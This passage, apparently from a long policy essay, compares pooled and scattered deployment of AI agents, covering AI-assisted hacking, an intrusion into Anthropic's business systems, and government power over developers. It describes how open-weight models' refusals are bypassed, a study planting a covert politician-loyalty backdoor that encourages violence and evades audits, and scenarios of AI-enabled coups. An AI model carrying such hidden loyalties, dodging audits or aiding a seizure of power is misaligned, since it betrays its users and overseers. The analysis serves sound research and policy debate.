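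The attack's cost matters as much as its success. At the invented value of $200 per agent, a $168 attack recovers its cost from a single agent. A real criminal would have further costs, including getting a capable model without safeguards and turning the access into money. Even so, the result weakens the arguments for both pooling agents and scattering them. A pool's owner can't rely on careful design alone, and scattered operators, many of whom are probably less careful than the designers of Zero Energy, can no longer count on being too small to attack.

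Zero Energy had no team to respond to alarms, but the owner of a large pool can afford one. Two exercises by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) suggest how much that can matter. In August 2026, CISA described how its testers had got into both a water facility and a government organisation (Starks 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). The water facility quickly isolated the testers and stopped them from going further. The government organisation received security alerts but failed to act on them.

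CISA's exercises covered only two organisations, too few to measure the benefit of a response team. The testers were people, so the exercises also don't show how a team would fare against GPT-6.2 Astra. They do show that an attacker can get into a system without taking it over. They also weaken a simple version of the argument for a single guarded environment, because its owner could pay for an alarm system and still ignore the alarms.

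Defenders also have to keep improving. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that leading models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, which implies almost a sixfold increase in a year. A security budget that grows only with the number of agents would not keep up unless each dollar also bought more protection, for instance because defenders used the same models to find and fix flaws.

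Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured how well models attack real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones, but neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite". Spending on the strongest defences therefore still gave some protection against GPT-6 Astra, though the comparison doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra.

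A few large companies increase their defences as the stakes rise. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI said it had therefore stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls. An operator with a dozen agents would struggle to do the same. But this is the company's own account, and outsiders can't judge from the extra testing how hard the company would be to break into.

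### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, outsiders gained access to some systems at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic confirmed limited access. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws and report them.

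凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Washington Post, gives more detail. According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then got in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. The 12 hours in the headline presumably leave out the failed attempts.

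Through this software, Cathedral reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and internal chats about advanced AI models. The systems also held some business contacts and basic user account records. Anthropic says the intruders did not reach customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. Its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access that day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws, and kept the affected software off until the suppliers confirmed repairs.

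Cathedral argues that the intrusion shows how weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits from alarm, while Anthropic has an interest in making the intrusion look small.

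Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, connecting outside applications to a company's systems is risky for everyone, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

The most valuable systems appear to have stayed secure, which gives some support to the case for concentration. According to Anthropic, the intruders never reached the shared service that runs its models for agents in many places. Monitoring also ended the intrusion within a day, but by then Cathedral had already read sensitive records.

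Anthropic's defences depended partly on other companies. Every outside tool with access to a company's records is another place from which they can leak, although the leak formula treats the company as one site. One such tool, Drift, gave a thief a way into hundreds of companies. If a company connects thirty tools and each has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of letting an intruder in, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 26 per cent. A large pool will usually connect to more tools than a small operator. Its owner can check the suppliers more thoroughly, but must also limit what each tool can reach, because one of them will probably let an intruder in within a few years.

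## The view that agents should be spread across many operators

If an intruder will probably break into at least one environment within a few years, it matters how much each environment contains. Advocates of distributed deployment would keep every environment small and give each to a different operator. They expect four benefits: a limit on the loss from any one break-in, data that stays with the people it concerns, no single switch that stops or changes every agent, and wider access to good defensive tools. Most of them are arguing about who should hold powerful AI models, so some of their reasons apply to working agents better than others.

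### Small environments and local data

An attacker who breaks into a firm with twelve agents gets only what those agents can reach, and has to start again to attack another firm. This limit holds only if the two firms share nothing the attacker could use against both. The companies that lost data through Drift were separate in most respects, but one supplier held credentials for all of them.

Spreading agents across many operators can also reduce how much data there is to steal. An agent on a hosted model sends the emails and documents it reads to the developer's servers, but an operator that downloads an open-weight model can process them on its own machines. In *Agents of Change*, a 2025 report from Carnegie Mellon University, Krejsa and von Davier expect a mixture of the two. Phones and laptops would handle simple tasks, a company's own servers would take harder ones, and only the hardest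 would go to a cloud service, so sensitive data would be sent outside the company less often. Falling prices made this look practical. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, reportedly cost a tenth as much to run as comparable OpenAI models.

Krejsa and von Davier also expected local systems to reduce the vulnerabilities of centralised data centres. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites the following year partly support this, since a firm in Dubai that ran its agents in its own office would have kept them running for as long as it had power.

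But they warn that scattered agents could have "a larger, looser attack surface", and that running them well might take so much specialist knowledge and equipment that only rich institutions could do it. Small operators would then lack the skill to protect their own agents.

### No single switch

A developer can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, counts it as a benefit of open weights that providers cannot alter or retire a model already in use. A hospital that has tested its agents on one version of an open-weight model can keep using that version as long as it likes.

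In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the software entrepreneur Andy Konwinski gives an example of concentrated control. Anthropic had a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. It reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski is less concerned about the policy than about the company's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision. If someone runs all their agents on one hosted model, a hidden change to it could make them all worse at once.

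Konwinski's broader argument is that safety comes from correcting errors, which requires many people free to look for them, and he cites medicine, aviation and engineering as examples. Aviation is an awkward example because regulators can ground every aircraft of one type when investigators find a fault, whereas nobody can shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. More researchers should find more faults, but somebody still has to make sure each one is fixed in every copy.

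He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he doesn't want openness regardless of the risks. He proposes a research commons, funded with public and philanthropic money, that would give independent scientists computing power and access to leading models. Such a commons might well run on a few large clusters, so it would spread control more widely than hardware.

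People who own a model can also use it without permission or an internet connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. The model keeps working if a data centre fails or a company changes its terms.

### Who pays for security, and who gets the tools

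The case for one guarded environment assumes that a rich owner will spend its money on the right defences. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute questions that assumption in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*. For a decade and a half, she writes, the technology industry left security largely to giants such as Google and Apple, which could afford scarce engineers. These companies provided the security they needed to sell their products, but did not protect people's data from being collected by the companies themselves. They paid to maintain OpenSSL, a shared piece of free software, after a flaw called Heartbleed compromised web traffic worldwide, but she says the money was never enough.

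Myers West argues that agents make this worse because companies now want access to far more personal data and permission to act on it. She has a point that a rich owner may guard the wrong things, but that doesn't mean a thousand poor owners would do better, and she doesn't say they would. She thinks publishing model weights changes little while a few companies own the computers. She has more confidence in independent testing backed by real penalties, and in steady funding for shared software.

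A more direct argument is that downloadable models give small operators defensive tools they might not otherwise get. When Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could produce sophisticated attacks on its own, it gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports that the British government uses leading models to find flaws that once would have taken weeks or months to discover. A firm with a dozen agents is unlikely to be on a list of trusted defenders, but it can download a model.

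Cheap models also weaken the argument that only a large pool can afford continuous monitoring. Krejsa and von Davier note that until recently a team of defensive agents would have cost too much for all but the best-funded organisations. AISI put the cost of a long test run at $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, compared with roughly $85 with two of Anthropic's models. A small operator with a security budget of $1,000 a year could buy about 840 runs of that length with DeepSeek V4-Pro, or more than two a day. However, AISI's runs were simulated attacks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker than the Anthropic models.

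Somebody also has to trust the defensive agent enough to let it act. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a defensive agent that shuts down the wrong system causes an outage. Myers West mentions an AWS outage that occurred after an agent Amazon was using internally wiped part of a system's environment.

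### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Attackers can download the same models, so the threat they pose depends heavily on how good those models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a common index of benchmarks and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

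Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the best existing model is longer.

Open-weight models seem to trail closed models by more in cybersecurity than in general ability. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

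The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests.

In July, AISI estimated that open models trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December, suggests that the gap has broadly held. Meanwhile, the models that anyone can download have become more capable. Kimi now does about as well on three new test networks as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the best closed models in June.

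Advocates can welcome this, because an operator that runs its own agents gives up only a few months of progress. Opponents worry that the same short lag will make today's most dangerous abilities available within months without a developer's oversight. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight progress has overtaken the debate about restricting closed models. That seems too strong, given how many flaws Anthropic's selected defenders found with a few months' head start.

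### From release to misuse

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people copy them to machines the developer can't see, and the developer can't take the copies back. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block requests, ban users and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the main protection left is whatever training the model received to refuse harmful requests.

AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. Sometimes they don't need to, since AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again a few times. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, which develops GLM-5.3, so this comparison calls for some caution, but AISI's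 results with DeepSeek also suggest that such safeguards can be easy to bypass.

A model that will comply still needs tools, so the user connects it to a harness that supplies hacking software and tracks progress. Many of these harnesses were first built for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. The user then names a target, and the agent searches whatever the target exposes to the internet. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports an account by an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike of an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker gave the agent rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

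Honest operators are also harder to protect when they use downloaded models. Nobody keeps a register of agents running on these models, so nobody knows how many there are, who runs them or which still have their safeguards. If researchers discover that a certain phrase makes a hosted model leak passwords, its developer can fix the model for every customer, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people install it.

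### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, describes real-world attacks of this kind and reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers paired automated tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models, so keeping a model closed doesn't keep every criminal out, although its developer can shut a resold account it spots.

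The consequences ranged from outages to compromised systems and affected both large and small institutions. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the most prominent tool was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. Neither Johnson nor Martin says how many incidents there were or how many involved open-weight models, so it is hard to judge how much of the rise comes from open release.

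The details are somewhat reassuring for the advocates. None of the weaknesses was new, and the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily. The NCSC says that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. If so, to survive the current wave of attacks, an operator with a dozen agents needs to install updates, remove forgotten keys and limit what each account can do, but it doesn't need five people on watch.

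Still, these attacks succeeded because many organisations had not taken those steps, and distributed deployment would require many more to take them. The NCSC's finding also covers only the attacks it knows about. Stealthy attacks would be harder to count, and the NCSC warns that future tools may be designed more for stealth.

### Uneven repairs

Of all good practices, prompt repair is the hardest to achieve when agents are spread across many operators. Suppose that 1,000 operators run the same flawed software and that, each week, half of those still exposed install the fix. About 906 remain open to attack after a day, and about 62 after four weeks. The average operator is exposed for ten days. If the same agents were in one pool and its owner took three days to install the fix, all of them would be exposed for three days and none afterward.

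The first few days matter more than they used to, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes some Firefox security fixes before it sends them to users. The model used these fixes to build working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have read files and stolen saved passwords just by getting a victim to load a web page.

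No operator could have installed those updates, because Mozilla had not yet shipped them. A pool whose agents used Firefox would have been exposed too, so the software's maker is responsible for this part of the problem. After the update ships, however, the delay depends on each operator. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants IT teams to patch within hours, which would be hard for a firm with no IT team.

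### Rare large losses and frequent small ones

A pool and a scattered population therefore tend to fail in different ways.

| | One well-guarded pool | Many small operators |
|---|---|---|
| **Break-ins** | Rare | Frequent, somewhere in the population |
| **Loss from each** | Up to everything the pool's agents can reach | What one operator's agents can reach |
| **Chance of noticing** | Good, if the owner acts on its alarms | Poor for operators who keep no watch |
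| **Recovery** | One very large repair | Many small repairs, competing for the same specialists |

Whether a single pool or many separate operators is worse depends on how harm grows with the size of an incident. In the earlier invented example, a break-in captures a pool of 1,000 agents in one year out of 100, so the average loss is ten agents a year. If 1,000 operators with weaker defences, running one agent each, lose 30 agents a year, one at a time, the pool loses a third as many agents on average.

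But losing 1,000 agents on the same day may do more than 1,000 times the harm of losing one. If the agents schedule operations in hospitals, no neighbouring hospital has spare capacity to help. Let the harm from losing x agents at once be x^a, where a is 1 if harm grows in proportion to size and larger if it grows faster. The expected harm in a year is then

pool: 0.01 × 1,000^a

scattered agents: 30 × 1^a = 30

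The two are equal when a is about 1.16, so dispersal is better on average if doubling the size of an incident multiplies the harm by more than about 2.2. Harm probably grows that fast when incidents affect hospitals or power grids, but probably not when they involve stolen shopping accounts, because a bank can cancel a thousand cards almost as easily as ten.

Small losses can also add up to a large one when they happen at the same time. In December, Kobie (2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some security firms can't keep up with the number of incidents, with AI cited as the cause, though not everyone in the industry agrees. A firm that loses one agent in a quiet month can hire help, but if thousands of others need the same specialists that month, it may have to wait while the damage grows.

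### When one agent is enough

The comparison above measures an incident by the number of agents that an attacker captures. But an agent can also harm people who have no connection with its operator, and the size of the agent's environment doesn't limit that damage. For example, one person with GLM-5.3 and $1,000 could have prepared an attack on any of Firefox's about 200 million users who visited a malicious page before receiving the update.

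Spreading agents across many operators is least effective against this kind of harm. One malicious or careless operator is enough to cause it, and each added operator raises the chance that there is one. Nobody can switch the agent off from outside, either. *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a hypothetical case in which a jilted man orders an agent to terrorise his former partner and copy itself. He comes to regret it but can't stop the agent, which by then is running on thousands of computers.

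A captured pool could also do great harm to outsiders, and with many more agents, but its owner would at least have a way to stop them. That advantage matters more as individual agents become more capable. The attacks that the NCSC described in November used known weaknesses and cheap models, so they were still mostly of the frequent, preventable kind. A week later, after GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest test network, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that such models change the "risk calculus for all organisations". Both models are closed, but if downloadable models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, people will be able to download equally capable models by about the middle of 2027.

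## The view that the main danger is who controls the pool

An owner who can stop every agent in a pool can usually also give them all new instructions. That power is useful in an emergency, but it leads some people to distrust pools even if no outsider ever gets in. The lawful operator has it, and so does an employee with the right permissions or a government that can give the operator orders. If any of them tried to misuse the agents, they would almost certainly succeed, with very little effort or expense.

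### Control without a break-in

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complying meant disabling both models for all customers. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the demonstration it reviewed showed only minor flaws that were already known.

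Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented. A single letter cut off access to a model that, by Anthropic's count, served hundreds of millions of people.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

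The government only switched the models off, which is a much cruder kind of control than directing what they do. Also, not every use of such power is an abuse. Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

A year earlier, one employee had changed what an AI system told people across a social network. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to users of X. xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). The employee had edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a company attaches to every conversation. xAI admitted that its review process for such edits "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for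 ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025).

The meddling with Grok's instructions was clumsy and happened in public, so users noticed it almost at once. Few would notice a subtler instruction, such as one to favour a particular seller. Grok was also just answering questions, whereas a pool of agents with access to email and payments could have acted on the same edit.

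Lawful operators don't need to get around a review. Konwinski objected to Anthropic's policy of letting its product silently give some users worse answers, but Anthropic was using its ordinary authority over its own service.

### Fewer witnesses

Security against outsiders may also make misconduct by insiders easier to hide. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that the leaders of the first project to build AGI will keep it secret for months. The project would tighten security and divide its staff into silos. A few dozen people would then judge whether the systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

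The essay also explains why even executives who wanted power for themselves would involve the White House. If the president learned of the project from a whistleblower, he might shut it down, but if he already knew and had accepted that secrecy was vital, he would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

The formula used earlier for leaks also applies to whistleblowing. Suppose that each person who knows about an abuse has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If 1,000 people know, somebody will almost certainly report it. If only 30 know, the chance of a report is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26 per cent. A company that restricts access to protect its secrets from spies also reduces the number of possible witnesses in this way.

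The secrecy may also fail to keep out spies. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, kept it secret from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding, but according to the essay, the Soviet Union still learned of it.

More people can observe a commercial pool than a secret project, but each customer sees only what their own agent does. If the operator steered every agent slightly towards one supplier, somebody would have to compare thousands of purchases to notice the pattern, and the operator may be the only one with the records.

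### What a merger of developers would change

Hadshar and Davidson's note for Forethought gives the most detailed account of how a merger of AGI projects could concentrate power, and much of that account also applies to companies that run agents.

Rival developers can expose wrongdoing because they have the expertise to recognise it and a commercial reason to publicise it. Competition also pushes each developer to guarantee that its AI serves its users and not the company. The June dispute is a small example of how having more than one developer helps. Anthropic argued that the government was overreacting by pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what the demonstration had shown, a comparison nobody could have made if there were only one developer.

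A merger would also worsen everyone else's access to AI. Competing companies have strong reasons to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project could keep its best systems for itself without losing customers to a rival. Outsiders would then have weaker tools for running their businesses, checking the project's claims or resisting it. Similarly, the owner of a pool could run its strongest agents for its own benefit and rent out weaker ones.

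The project would also have closer ties to the US government. Hadshar and Davidson expect officials to work more closely with each project if there are fewer projects, because there is only one president, whose time is limited. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would each be less able to check the other.

Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon suggest that a company can be penalized for exercising that check even now. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Since June, Anthropic has promised to give federal authorities new models to test before release. The government could still choose other suppliers and Anthropic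 had other customers, but if there were only one project, neither would have much of an alternative.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for nationalisation because such a dangerous technology can't be left to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both state control and state ownership. They disagree about whether to fear control by companies or by the state. Nationalisation would transfer control from companies to the state without reducing the number of agents that a single authority could direct.

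### Loyalties hidden in a model

The note's last mechanism is the secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances one person's or organisation's interests while appearing to work normally. A single project could probably install one with less risk of discovery, because there would be fewer independent experts to examine the models.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how hard it is to detect a simple secret loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even through violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The training data also included conversations about similar politicians in which the model refused, so that it would learn to favour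 only one.

The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations meant to trigger it, compared with at most 2.5 per cent of those where the user's views didn't fit and at most 1 per cent of those about another politician. Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models, from asking directly to writing the start of an incriminating answer for the model to complete. Auditors who knew what triggered the loyalty but not whom it served never found it. When they knew the politician's name, no method succeeded more than 17 per cent of the time.

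Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model read a sample of the conversations and picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though it raised more false alarms as the planted examples became rarer. But outsiders seldom see a company's training data, so the people best placed to run this check work for the developer, whose leaders may have planted the loyalty.

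The experiment used small models, and the auditors could only question them. Lamerton and Roger note that other researchers have recovered hidden objectives with methods that examine a model's internal workings. These methods also need access that a closed developer controls.

The one observation from a model in public use comes from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference. It reports that a leading model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This resembles loyalty to that person, but a model could pick up the habit in training without anyone intending it.

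Government auditors may not be independent either. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the only agencies able to look for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch. The executive has great influence over AI developers and could want models loyal to it.

### Doing without accomplices

Hadshar and Davidson most fear that a small group could take permanent control of a country. With Lukas Finnveden, they explain how in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report Forethought published in April 2025. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn others. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

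The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts, and these could pass every security test before taking part in a coup. Or a few insiders could keep AI with superhuman abilities in hacking, strategy or weapons design for themselves, and use it to gain power until a coup was possible.

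Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is about 77 per cent. Real refusals are not independent, since people watch what their colleagues do, but the number of people needed still matters a great deal.

If a ministry ran all its agents in one shared environment, whoever held the administrator's account could redirect them without having to persuade a hundred officials. The report recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a plotter would have to control more than one. Developers could also train agents to refuse illegal orders, but this would offer little protection if the person giving the orders could also retrain the agents.

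This forecast depends on AI that can replace most of the people a government relies on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably holds that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone predicting it must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the people who would have resisted would no longer have jobs from which to do it. It is less clear that courts, voters and rival agencies would let one person gain control over that many jobs.

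### Capability and place

Hadshar and Davidson are mainly concerned with the concentration of capability, where only a few organisations hold the strongest agents. Most of the security arguments about pools are instead about the concentration of many agents in one environment.

A few institutions can control a model that runs in many places, and Fable 5 is an example. ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported that when Fable 5 returned in July, it was available first on Anthropic's own platforms, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. A customer who switched clouds would still depend on Anthropic and the US government. The international AGI project described earlier would be similar, with data centres in many countries but one governing body.

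On Moltbook, by contrast, all the agents used one site, but their owners brought them, so running the site required no advanced AI. The site's operator could have altered what every agent read, but an owner who lost trust in him could have disconnected their agent and kept using it elsewhere.

Both kinds of concentration are present when one company develops the strongest agents and runs every copy in its own data centres, but not when unconnected firms run open-weight models on their own machines. The June letter cut off Anthropic's customers, but no order to a developer could have cut off these firms.

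Keeping intruders out of a pool and limiting its developer's power call for different remedies. Splitting the pool among several sites limits what an intruder can reach, but it hardly affects who is in charge if the same developer still controls the model at every site. Breaking up the developer would do little to protect agents from intruders if they all remain on one badly guarded platform.

### Checks on a single project

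Supporters of centralisation can reply that rules could limit a single project's power, and Hadshar and Davidson suggest several themselves. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The project could be required to publish its capabilities and risk analyses. The law could also forbid it to invest in media companies, pay for advertising or lobby politicians.

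They object that such rules would be a matter of policy, which is "easier to go back on" than competition. A company with rivals loses its customers if it stops selling good products, whereas a single project that stops sharing access breaks a rule, and may by then be powerful enough to ignore whoever enforces it. They have seen no plan that seems nearly strong enough to prevent this, though they think one might exist.

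Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) proposes a different check. It considers the possibility that the first AGI project gains such a large advantage that it effectively becomes a world government. It argues that a coalition of democracies should therefore run the project under an agreement that expires after a set number of years, as the early agreements for the satellite organisation Intelsat did. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain control by rapidly adding citizens, including digital ones.

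An expiry date helps only if the project is still weak enough for others to enforce it. The proposal accepts that after a very rapid advance, the project itself would choose whether to give power back. It also argues that a private company is less likely than a government-led project to become a world government, because the company's own government has far more force and can intervene. The June order supports that argument, since Anthropic complied the day it received the letter. But a government that can overrule any company also needs checks on its power, and in June the government acted without giving Anthropic its detailed reasons.

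### Whether power concentrates anyway

Merging several firms adds less danger if power would end up in a few hands anyway. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to expect that concentration. When growth is exponential, a follower who stays a fixed time behind the leader keeps the same fraction of the leader's strength. If the growth rate keeps rising, that fraction shrinks, even though both are on the same path.

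Suppose that two firms follow the same path, one of them six months behind. If strength doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as strong. Now suppose that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

| Leader's doublings so far | Months since the leader started | Leader's strength relative to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.5 times |
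| 2 | 18 | 2 times |
| 3 | 21 | 3 times |
| 4 | 22.5 | 5 times |

These doublings fit the curve strength = 24 ÷ (24 − t), where t is months since the start. Growth can't follow this curve forever, because it becomes infinite at 24 months, and shortages of chips or electricity would slow growth long before then. The follower might also catch up by copying the leader. Still, a lead of a few months could matter much more during accelerating growth than it does now.

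Hadshar and Davidson accept that a merger adds less concentration if power would concentrate anyway, but they don't think a single winner is inevitable. Rising costs should reduce the number of developers, but if revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two can survive. Governments could also make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power.

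Even so, there can be fewer independent controllers than firms. Sobhan reports that in June OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, but the same government influenced who could use both companies' latest models. A third American company would have added little protection for someone in Europe worried about losing access.

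### Other dangers that might matter more

A serious risk of concentrated power could still be worth accepting if centralisation prevented something worse. A single project might have more time to make its AI safe because it would have no Western rivals to race, and it might keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these benefits outweigh the risk. They put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's estimates, and they haven't modelled the trade-off.

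An example with invented figures shows how much depends on that estimate. Suppose a merger cuts the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth and raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by three percentage points. If the chance of a takeover starts at 10 per cent, the merger lowers it by two points, so the merger is worthwhile only if a takeover is more than one and a half times as bad as a dictatorship. If the chance starts at 30 per cent, the merger lowers it by six points and is worthwhile if a takeover is more than half as bad as a dictatorship.

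But a merger might not make a takeover less likely. Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond by speeding up its own work, which could leave less time for safety. The AI Futures Project essay adds that secrecy increases both dangers, because a tiny group is more likely to overlook signs that its AI has the wrong goals. Its author once thought openness would only intensify the race, but came to believe rivals would race about as hard anyway.

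The essay's compromise is to secure the model weights but open the project to scrutiny. The developer would publish what its systems could do and why it thinks they are safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company, and employees could criticise the safety case in public. The same few people would still make the decisions, but many more could see what they were doing. This would not make the weights easier to steal, though foreign rivals would learn some things sooner.

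## Whether separated agents fail independently

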